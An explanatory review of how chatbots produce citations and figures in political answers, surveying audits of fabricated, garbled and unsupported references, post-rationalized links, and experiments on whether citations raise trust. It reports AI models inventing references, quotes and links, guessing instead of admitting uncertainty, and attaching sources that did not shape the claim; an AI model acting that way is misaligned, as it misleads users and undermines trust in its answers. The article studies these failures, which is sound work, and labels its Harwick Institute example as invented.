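# How citations and statistics in chatbot answers affect trust and political persuasion

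## What is a sourced-looking answer, and how does a chatbot produce one?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more text. Their replies to political questions often include named studies, links and exact figures. A sourced-looking answer is one that includes such details, whether or not the sources exist or support its claims. Some researchers check the sources in these answers, while others measure how the sources affect readers.

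Here is a short example, made up for illustration, institute and figure included:

> Rent control tends to shrink the supply of rental housing. A 2021 report by the Harwick Institute found that cities which adopted it lost 12% of their rental units within ten years.

A reader can tell what the answer asserts and that someone could check it, by looking up the institute, using the year to narrow the search, and looking for the number in the report. A statement that someone could check against evidence is a fact-checkable claim, with or without a source attached. The reader can't tell from the two sentences whether the Harwick Institute exists, whether it published anything on rent control in 2021, whether the 12% is in there, or whether ten other reports found the opposite. Nor can the reader tell whether the chatbot searched the web first or wrote the answer with no document to draw on.

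### How citations and figures fail

Suppose the reader goes looking for the report. There are four ways to be disappointed:

- No such report exists. This is a fabricated citation.
- The report exists, but the answer garbles its details: it came out in 2018, say, or a different institute wrote it.
- The report exists as described and does not say what the answer attributes to it. This is an unsupported citation.
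- The report does say it, but it is a poor thing to lean on. A landlords' association paid for it, or the answer picked it out of a literature that mostly disagrees.

The line between a fabricated reference and a garbled one is unclear, and researchers draw it in different places. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes "chimeric" references, which combine plausible and partly real details into a publication that does not exist. One credits a paper called ContrastiveMix to Lin, Chen and Liu and gives it a subtitle about spoken language, but the real ContrastiveMix is by Do, Lee and Hwang and deals with search across languages. İlter counts this as fabrication, but counts a reference as an error in the details if it only alters the title or an author's name and the work is still identifiable. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 bad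 references that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Ansari classed 66 as total inventions and 27 as blends of real and false details, though only one person did the sorting, so the exact split deserves little weight. The paper calls both kinds hallucinated citations. Two audits of the same reference list could therefore report different numbers of fabrications just because they draw the line differently.

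A working link is also weak evidence that a reference is accurate. Among the 100 references, Ansari coded a valid identifier that opened a different paper as the main fault in four and as a secondary fault in 29. İlter found a reference whose identifier led to the right paper, which would have reassured a reader who clicked it, but the reference had an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title.

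Unsupported citations are harder to catch because their bibliographic details are correct, so a database lookup finds nothing wrong. For this reason, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) puts them at the top of its three-level scale, along with selective quotation. Someone has to read the source to catch them, and even that may not help when the source itself is bad. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that an answer can cite a document correctly and still be wrong because the document is wrong.

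A figure can be wrong or misleading even without a citation. The 12% might be invented, meaning nobody ever measured it. It might be misattributed, because a university team found it rather than whoever the answer credits, or because it describes one city rather than "cities", or only the flats that came under rent control. Or it might be true, properly credited and still misleading. If similar cities without rent control lost 11% over the same decade, the policy explains very little. If owners sold the flats to people who then lived in them, the rental stock shrank but the housing stock did not. Misleading someone with statements that are each true is called paltering, and a checker who verifies sentences one at a time will miss it. Bibliographic databases are little help with these problems because they list works, not numbers.

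### Writing a reference from memory

A language model without a search tool writes a reference the same way it writes everything else, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, selects one and adds it to the text. In an answer about rent control, for example, after "A 2021 report by the", the names of think tanks that appear near rent control in the training text become likely. The selected name then changes the probabilities of the verb, percentage and time span that follow. The model doesn't consult a record of reports at any step, so each part of the reference can be likely given the parts before it even if the whole reference matches no existing document.

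Experiments suggest that a chatbot can get some parts of a reference right and others wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine openly available models produce 108,000 references on computer science topics and checked each part of the reference separately. Author names were wrong far more often than titles, venues or years. Changing the citation style made no measurable difference. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect wrong entries from one model's internal activity. These worked well on the part of the reference they were trained on, but a classifier trained to spot wrong authors did little better than chance on wrong titles. That model, at least, seems to have no single internal mark of a fake reference.

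How much a model gets right depends heavily on how often the topic appears in its training text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored every reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted this curve:

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀P + 0.46 · log₁₀S − 5.19)

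P is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the curve gives about 0.8 on a topic with a million works and about 0.4 on one with a hundred. It accounts for about 60% of the variation.

Near the bottom of the curve, models repeat templates. One very small model gave nine political science references, eight of which were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971) with different years. Another cited an author called Smith in all 24 topics. Further up the curve, models retrieve real works but get some of the bibliographic details wrong. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model mostly made up the records of papers with fewer than about 90 citations, and reproduced the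 records of those with more than about 1,200 almost word for word.

Smith co-founded the reference checker that scored the outputs, although the other four authors tested the checker against human judgement and found 94% agreement. The study is also correlational and covers only scholarly references, and the curve has not been tested on numbers. The study still gives some reason to worry about political questions, where the relevant document is often a recent report on a local policy that few people have cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found that all ten models in another test fabricated references more often when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. Overall fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%.

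Naser also reports that none of the ten produced a formal citation unless the prompt asked for one, which would mean that they invent citations only on request. But the software that scanned the answers counted a citation only if it had at least two signs of a formal reference, such as an author with a year and a journal name. It would probably have missed "a 2021 report by the Harwick Institute," which is how sources tend to appear in conversation.

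Ansari traced one of the 100 bad references to the bibliography of an earlier preprint, which suggests that a model had copied someone else's fabrication from its training data instead of inventing one.

### Why training rewards a guess

It is tempting to blame the token-by-token writing itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, think this is a mistake, since people also produce one word at a time. Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a person lets anyone deduce their birthday, and nothing about rent control implies that a report came out in 2021 and not 2019. For facts of this kind they prove a lower bound on the error rate, which holds with 99% probability:

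err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears exactly once, |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. With a lot of data, many possible wrong answers and a well-calibrated model, the subtracted terms are small and the bound is roughly sr. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

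Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but the usual grading rewards guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds a tenth of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined grade this way. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% confident. In their example, three chatbots answering without web search each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

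The argument identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how many invented references result from it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other possible explanations: a proof that no language model can be free of error on every possible input, and training on human preferences, which may favour agreeable answers. Kalai and colleagues dispute that invention is inevitable, because a system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent an answer.

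The wording of the request matters too. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) told GPT-4.1 to return structured entries with no explanations, which left it no way to decline. The paper suggests that this encourages plausible entries for works that don't exist. Smith and colleagues likewise asked for ten references and banned all commentary, so some of the invented references in such experiments may result from the instructions.

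There is evidence that models have an internal signal that could stop them from inventing answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues found internal representations that track whether a model recognises a named person or thing. By altering these, they could make the model invent attributes for unknown names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes a similar finding by Anthropic about its model Claude, which declines to answer by default. Recognising a name switches that default off, so Claude can invent an answer when it recognises a name but lacks the facts about it. If this also applies to sources, a model would be more likely to invent material from a famous think tank than from an obscure one.

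### Searching first and attaching links

Most current chatbots can also search. When one does, the system turns the question into a search query, collects pages, extracts passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's input, a process called retrieval. The model then writes an answer, and the system adds links either during the writing or afterwards.

Every step can introduce an error. A query such as "rent control reduces housing supply" tends to return pages that agree. The top-ranked page may be out of date or partisan. A short passage can leave out the sentence that qualified the figure (in the experiment described below, Wallat and colleagues cut Wikipedia into pieces of 100 tokens and passed five to the model). The model may merge two sources, drop a "may", or attach the link to the sentence next to the one it supports. If the search finds nothing useful, the grading still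 rewards a guess, as Kalai and colleagues note. Retrieval makes links to nonexistent pages less likely, so the main worry is sources that are badly chosen or don't support the claim.

Some chatbots add links after writing the answer. In some of these systems, the model answers from memory and a second process then looks for pages that agree. In others, the model reads retrieved pages and writes an answer, and the system then runs a new search for something to cite. In both designs, the link shows where the system found support for the claim, which may be unrelated to where the claim came from.

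Wallat and colleagues use this gap to distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. For the citation to be faithful, the document must also have been retrieved and have causally influenced the statement. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this from its training text, then attaches a page that says the same. They call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and on the screen it looks the same as a faithful one.

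To test for this, the researchers used Command R+, a Cohere model built to answer questions from documents and trained to cite them. They collected its answers to ordinary factual questions and picked out short phrases, two to four tokens on average, that it had attributed to a source. Then they added each phrase, without context, to the end of a different document and ran the question again. In cases where the same statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% when it had been cited for something else.

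The paper's headline figure of "up to 57%" is therefore the highest of three results, and it comes from one model. The test also may not isolate what it is meant to measure. It shows that links go to pages with matching words, but a model could match words carelessly even when its claim did come from the documents. Still, if a link moves to a page because someone pasted "Emperor penguin" at the bottom, it is weak evidence of where the claim came from.

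Whether the source shaped the claim may not matter much to someone who only wants to know if the claim is true, as long as the linked page is sound and supports it. It matters more on contested questions such as rent control, where a model can nearly always find a page that agrees with what it would have written whatever the search returned. The reader will take the link as a sign that the model based its claim on the evidence.

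### Credibility, preference and persuasion

Studies of how these answers affect readers measure three different things, which people often confuse. A credibility rating is a reader's score of how accurate, believable or trustworthy an answer is. A preference is a reader's choice between two answers. A persuasive effect is the change in opinion or belief that an answer or conversation causes, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

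In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let visitors to a website ask their own questions, compare answers from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and vote for the one they liked better. The 12,652 votes tended to go to answers with more citations, but also to longer answers. The analysis is correlational, so it can't show what a given voter was responding to. The votes also didn't record whether voters believed the answer they chose, and some may have distrusted both.

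A high credibility rating doesn't imply a change of mind either. A tenant might rate the Harwick answer nine out of ten for accuracy and still support rent control as much as before, because she had already heard that it reduces supply and cares more about people being able to stay in their homes. Another reader might find the answer a bit slick, rate it five, and still move several points against the policy because he remembered the 12% figure. A reader who already opposed rent control as strongly as the scale allows could rate the answer ten and show no change.

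Persuasive effects are also the hardest of the three to establish. Researchers can collect a rating or a vote just by showing someone the answer, but to measure an effect they need a comparison group, normally similar people randomly assigned to read something else. To attribute the effect to the citations, they need the comparison group to read the same answer without citations.

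## How often are the citations and figures in chatbot answers wrong?

Published error rates for chatbot citations range from about 3% to well over half. Part of this variation reflects differences between chatbots, since some models invent far fewer citations than others and web search changes the kind of mistake they make. The rest arises because auditors counted different things as errors and calculated the rates from different totals.

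### References written from memory

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) is an early study that is usually used as the baseline. Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a total of 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics, then searched for all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were made up. Of the references that did exist, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. About a quarter of GPT-3.5's references and just over 60% of GPT-4's were therefore usable without correction. Both models are now obsolete, so these rates don't describe current chatbots.

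In a March 2026 audit, Naser asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral to list papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no search tool and were told to list at least eight papers each time. Software compared each of the 69,557 references with three databases of scholarly works and scored the match from 0 to 100, based mostly on the title. References that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated.

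GPT-5-mini did best at 11.4%, followed by GPT-5-nano at 23.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 28.9%. The other seven ranged from 33.5% to 56.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst. These are mostly small, cheap models, and Naser deliberately left out the largest ones.

The larger model had a lower error rate in both families where Naser could compare two models of the same generation. The rate was 33.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 49.4% for the smaller Scout, and GPT-5-mini had half the rate of GPT-5-nano. Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. The subject also mattered, with a rate of 26.6% for AI papers and 50.1% for structural engineering. Models with downloadable weights had almost the same rate as those without.

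The headline rates are probably too high, because the cut-off at 80 is strict. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and 71 turned out to be genuine. References in that band make up 58% of those the audit counts as hallucinated. Treating them all as real lowers the range across models to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the rate for all ten models combined from 42% to 17%. Only about 2.5% of the whole set resembled nothing in the databases.

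The rates may also be too low. The rate was 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for requests for foundational ones, which can't average to the overall rate of 42%. Some prompts in the study gave the model a list of candidate papers to choose from. If the overall totals include those easier prompts, the rates for references written purely from memory would be higher than the headline rates, but whether they do is unclear from the paper.

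Naser's finding that no model cited anything unprompted has a second weakness. The prompts in that part of the study included an instruction not to cite papers or authors, so the result mostly shows that the models followed it.

Naser tried three ways of catching bad references without a database:

- **Asking several models.** When only one model gave a title, it matched a database record 16.5% of the time. With two models the figure was 87.4%, and with three or more it was 95.6%.
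- **Asking the same model three times.** Titles that turned up once matched 28.6% of the time, and titles that turned up at least twice matched 88.9% of the time.
- **Looking at the text of the reference.** Bad references tended to have fewer authors, and only 5% included "et al.", against 22% of the verified ones. A classifier using 27 such features sorted 79% of references correctly. Calling every reference real would have got 58%.

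Given one verified and one rejected reference, the classifier would rate the rejected one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% for references from a model not in its training data. But many real papers were probably labeled fake in that data, so the classifier's performance is hard to interpret.

Keeping only the references that several models agree on is the most impressive filter, but it also discards real but obscure work that only one model cites, such as a little-read report on one city's rent control. It also can't catch an invented reference that several models learned from the same text, and Ansari's case of a copied fabrication suggests this can happen.

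### Links in answers that use search

Chatbots that can search the web for pages to cite still give some links that lead nowhere. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from two collections of answers. The first contains ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The second contains 168,021 links from three newer models' answers to 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields.

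If a link returned an error, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified the link as stale if they found an archived copy, which meant the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if they found none.

Across the ten systems, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were classified as hallucinated, meaning the page probably never existed. Two Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, at about 3%. The deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches many times and writes a long report, had the highest. Its average report had 113 links, so about 15 of them were probably hallucinated. OpenAI's deep research agent averaged 41 links per report, of which one or two would be hallucinated.

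None of the dead links from four OpenAI models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think this is consistent with the models generating web addresses instead of copying them from search results, but they couldn't inspect the systems to check.

In the larger collection, 8.2% of links were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate reached 17.4% in health care and medicine. When the researchers gave the three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each model.

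Rao and colleagues' claim that their hallucination rates are lower bounds seems too strong. The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented. They also left out links that blocked their software, nearly all of which worked in a browser. The sample size is unclear too, because the abstract gives 53,090 links for the first collection but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.

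### Whether the source supports the claim

A working link may lead to a page about something else. Liu, Zhang and Liang published the first well-known measurement of this problem in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), using human judges to check answers from four search chatbots: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The judges found that citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These two measures can differ widely. For example, an answer with ten factual sentences and a single accurate link would score 10% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

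*DeepTRACE* (2025) covers newer search chatbots and deep research agents, and it includes debate questions, which are similar to political ones. The research agents' citation accuracy was between 40% and 80%. Many statements had no support in any source the system listed, including 74.6% of those from YouChat's research agent and 97.5% from Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is doubtful for a product built around search, and failures to read the listed pages might explain part of it. Some systems also listed many links that they never cited in the text. The share of one-sided answers to debate questions ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5's research agent to 94.8% for Copilot's, so readers could have seen only one side of a debate even when the citations were accurate.

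The largest study in which people checked the answers is about news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. They put 30 questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on several criteria. For sourcing, they judged whether the cited sources supported the claims, and they could also mark down an answer that gave no source.

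They found a significant problem in 45% of answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, ahead of accuracy at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall sourcing figure falls to about 18%.

The citations in these examples failed in different ways. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave a detailed answer full of numbers, many of which were in neither of its two sources. Several assistants made up links to broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who clicked such a link would think NRK had quietly deleted a story on a polarizing topic. For an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine sources from the Flemish broadcaster VRT,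 including a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. It also used a satirical column as a factual source on why people dislike Tesla. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look like research but don't support the claims.

Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quote, 12% had significant errors in the quoting. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity reworded one quote and produced two others that the BBC could not find anywhere.

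These rates depend on the set-up. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users don't do. The judges also worked for organizations with a stake in the result. The report calls for these organizations to have more control over how AI companies use their content, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. That stake could affect whether a journalist rates an issue as "some" or "significant", though it wouldn't explain an invented quote. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

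A claim that its citation does not support may still be true, because the model may have taken it from its training text or from a page it read but did not cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) grouped claims in ChatGPT's answers by where their support appeared. Claims supported by the attached link had an average factuality score of 3.47, compared with 3.35 for those supported by a different link in the answer and 3.33 for those supported only by an uncited search result. Claims that none of these pages supported were less factual. A misplaced link is therefore weak evidence that a claim is wrong, and the lack of any supporting page is stronger evidence.

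*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no benchmark yet checks every step from a claim to its citation, the relevant passage, and the reliability of the source. For example, an answer that accurately repeated the Tesla satire would pass a test that only compared the claim with the cited page.

### Facts and figures recalled without search

Citation audits miss figures given without a source. The closest thing to a regular check on these figures is AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis that asks models factual questions about subjects including law, health, business and the social sciences. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*. They chose questions that are hard for leading models, gave the models no search tool and allowed them to decline to answer. The current version has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence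 Benchmarking Methodology*).

The company reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, which is roughly how often it guesses when it doesn't know.

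At its highest setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, the best result on the test. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it got about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate was a little over half because that rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the 21% of questions it didn't get right. A reader who took the rate to mean that half its answers were false would overestimate its errors by a factor of more than four.

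Current models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate also varies with a model's effort setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was only 4% at medium effort.

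A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the test (8%), presumably because it declines most of the questions. The rates also don't carry over to chatbots that search the web, since they could look up many of the answers. They are most relevant when a chatbot gives a precise percentage without searching, for example in answer to a question about rent control.

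Comparisons over time also need care. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The higher rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November may not mean the model got worse, because Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions from the test in between.

### Why the rates don't compare

The table puts the main results side by side.

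| Audit | What counted as a failure | Out of | Web search | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Invented reference | All references | No | 18% and 55% |
| Naser | No close match in three databases | All references | No | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Rao and colleagues | Dead link with no archived copy | All links | Yes | 3.0% to 13.3% |
| EBU | Significant sourcing problem | All answers | Yes | 31% |
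| Artificial Analysis | Wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly | No | 4% to 59% |

The audits without search used different models and asked for academic papers, while Rao and colleagues counted links of any kind. The drop in the last column from about half to about a tenth is therefore not a reliable measure of how much search reduces invented sources. A search chatbot can also do well on Rao and colleagues' measure by linking to a real page that has nothing to do with the claim.

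The error rate depends on what is counted. If a chatbot gives an answer with ten references and one is invented, the failure rate is 10% when counting references but 100% when counting answers with any failure. Published "hallucination rates" can also differ widely for a single model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. Artificial Analysis put the rate at 51%.

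Small rates per reference also add up over a long answer. If 5% of references are faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten references in an answer are sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one faulty reference is then:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 41 links and a rate of 3.5%, as for OpenAI's deep research agent, the same sum gives 77%.

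Errors in the same answer are probably not independent, because a model with little information about a topic is likely to get several references wrong at once. The share of answers with at least one bad reference could range from 5%, if every bad reference fell in an answer where all ten were bad, to 50%, if no answer had more than one. The 40% figure assumes independence and is close to the upper end, so clustering would mean fewer affected answers, with more bad references in each.

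### Invented references in public documents

Some invented references have got past the people who were supposed to check them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a well-known early case, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had fabricated. Rao and colleagues list the case among the harms from chatbot references.

The evidence is less direct for the report on children's health that the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission published in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the works it cited did not seem to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of one of them, said she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some links in the references contained a marker that ChatGPT adds to its citations. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government issued a corrected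 version. The markers are strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to gather references, but they don't show that it wrote the report's arguments or invented each of the seven missing works.

More is known about the report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government that year. The report, which cost about A$440,000, reviewed the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte removed these errors in a revised version, disclosed there that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work, and agreed to refund part of the fee. When the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors, Deloitte did not say. The government department said the corrections did not change the findings or recommendations.

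## Do citations make people trust an answer more?

Citations seem to raise trust in a chatbot's answer slightly. The main evidence is two randomized experiments from March and April 2024, one from MIT and the other from the University of Notre Dame and Deloitte. They have also given rise to a stronger claim, made in *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), that links and citations raised trust "even when those links and citations were incorrect or hallucinated". Both experiments included bad citations, but participants mostly had to open them or hover over them to find the problem, and most seem not to have looked.

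### The same answer with and without links

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 US adults online and showed each one answers to nine search questions. Five were policy debates: whether gun control and civilian oversight of the police each lead to more or less crime, whether universal healthcare is good for people's health, whether immigration takes or creates jobs, and whether higher taxes on the wealthy raise revenue. The other four asked about government policy on inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the harms of climate change. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear above search results. Li and Aral changed how the answers looked but not their wording.

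The researchers randomly assigned 785 people to see the answers with clickable reference links and 814 to see them without the links. Four other groups saw the same text: one as an ordinary search result, one after reading an explanation of AI search, one with colored highlighting that marked uncertain statements, and one with a made-up percentage of users who had found such information helpful.

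After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five scores to get a credibility rating. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend. The table shows how each group differed from people who saw a plain AI answer without links.

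| What the group saw | Credibility rating | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Ordinary search result | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| Helpfulness percentage | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.157 | −0.179 |

A gain of 0.091 is small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much ratings vary). Readers would produce the same gain by rating one of the five statements one point higher on a little under half of the answers.

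The gain is also less certain than the main analysis suggests. That analysis gives a p-value below 0.001, meaning that if links did nothing, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But it treats each person's nine ratings as independent evidence, even though some people are more trusting than others. To avoid this problem, Li and Aral also reshuffled people among the groups 500 times, and a gap that large appeared 3% of the time. That result fits a true effect of anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.17.

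The same check weakens the finding that people trust AI search less than ordinary search. Participants rated the text 0.043 higher when they thought it was an ordinary search result, but a gap of that size appeared in 27% of the reshuffles. The gap in willingness to share is better supported, because a gap of that size appeared in only 2.4% of the reshuffles.

Highlighting uncertainty lowered ratings more than links raised them. Green marked statements for which Google had supposedly found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or none. People gave ratings 0.338 lower when they saw only the orange marks than when they saw both colors.

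### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral put a bad link into some of the answers to test whether link quality mattered. Each person in the link group saw three answers with a bad link, chosen at random from seven of the nine questions. The bad link was broken for five of those seven questions and opened an irrelevant page for the other two.

Participants rated answers with a bad link 0.021 lower than answers with only good ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their willingness to share the answers also barely changed (−0.008). By subtraction, answers with a bad link still scored roughly 0.08 higher than answers with no links.

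This result is tentative because Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer, so nobody compared an answer backed entirely by bad sources with one backed by good sources. The data are also too noisy to rule out a loss. The reshuffling check suggests the true loss could be as large as about 0.07, which would cancel most of the gain from having links.

Most participants probably never found out that a link was bad. People in the link group spent about six seconds longer on each question and made 0.33 more clicks. If every extra click opened a link, they opened about one link for every three answers. The difference shrank as people worked through the questions. They spent no more time and made no more clicks when an answer contained a bad link. People clicked most on the first answer, but those whose first answer had a bad link didn't rate it measurably lower. Li and Aral had even warned everyone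 at the start that they might see fictitious information.

The experiment's most worrying evidence came from an accidental error in Google's answer about fighting inflation. The answer recommended more government spending and lower taxes, which fight deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral noticed the mistake and left this question out of the comparison between good and bad links, but they still showed the answer to everyone, and links significantly raised its credibility rating. The answer about vaccines also misstated its source, but links had no significant effect there.

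Li and Aral tested two kinds of bad link, but they did not cite a nonexistent study in the text of an answer, as in the Harwick Institute example. A broken link resembles a fabricated citation, but a reader takes in "a 2021 report by the Harwick Institute found" along with the claim, without looking at any link. A fabricated citation in the text could therefore affect trust more or less than a link does.

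### Which questions and which readers

Links significantly raised ratings for the answers on inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. They had no significant effect for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Police oversight was the only one of the five policy debates where links had a significant effect.

The experiment was too small to show which questions links work on. With about 1,600 ratings per question, a true effect of 0.09 would be significant only about a third of the time, so if links worked equally well on all nine questions, we would expect roughly the three significant results that were found. The results therefore don't show that links work only where people lack firm views, even though most Americans have heard plenty of arguments about guns and immigration and probably far fewer about police oversight boards.

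Li and Aral separately tested whether the effect of links on trust varied between questions, and it varied more than expected by chance (p = 0.03 after correcting for the number of tests). They found no such variation in the effect on willingness to share. The fairest reading is probably that links may matter less on the most divisive subjects, and that nobody has yet shown they raise trust on gun control or immigration.

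Links raised ratings more among people without a college degree, people who had never worked in technology, and Democrats. Because 58% of the sample leaned Democratic and only 24% leaned Republican, the average effect might be smaller in a politically balanced sample. People aged 65 or over were also underrepresented, making up 9% of the sample but 22% of US adults.

The effect of links didn't vary significantly with how often people used AI. This doesn't match Li and Aral's conclusion, which lists people with less AI experience among the more vulnerable.

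### Random citations on people's own questions

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions of their choice through a website that showed up to three sentences of each reply. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations were bracketed numbers that revealed a web address when the participant hovered over them.

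Some participants saw web addresses from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer. Others saw addresses that the search had returned for someone else's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The average rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Ratings with one or five citations were both significantly higher than with none, but the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. In Search Arena, by contrast, users tended to vote for answers with more citations.

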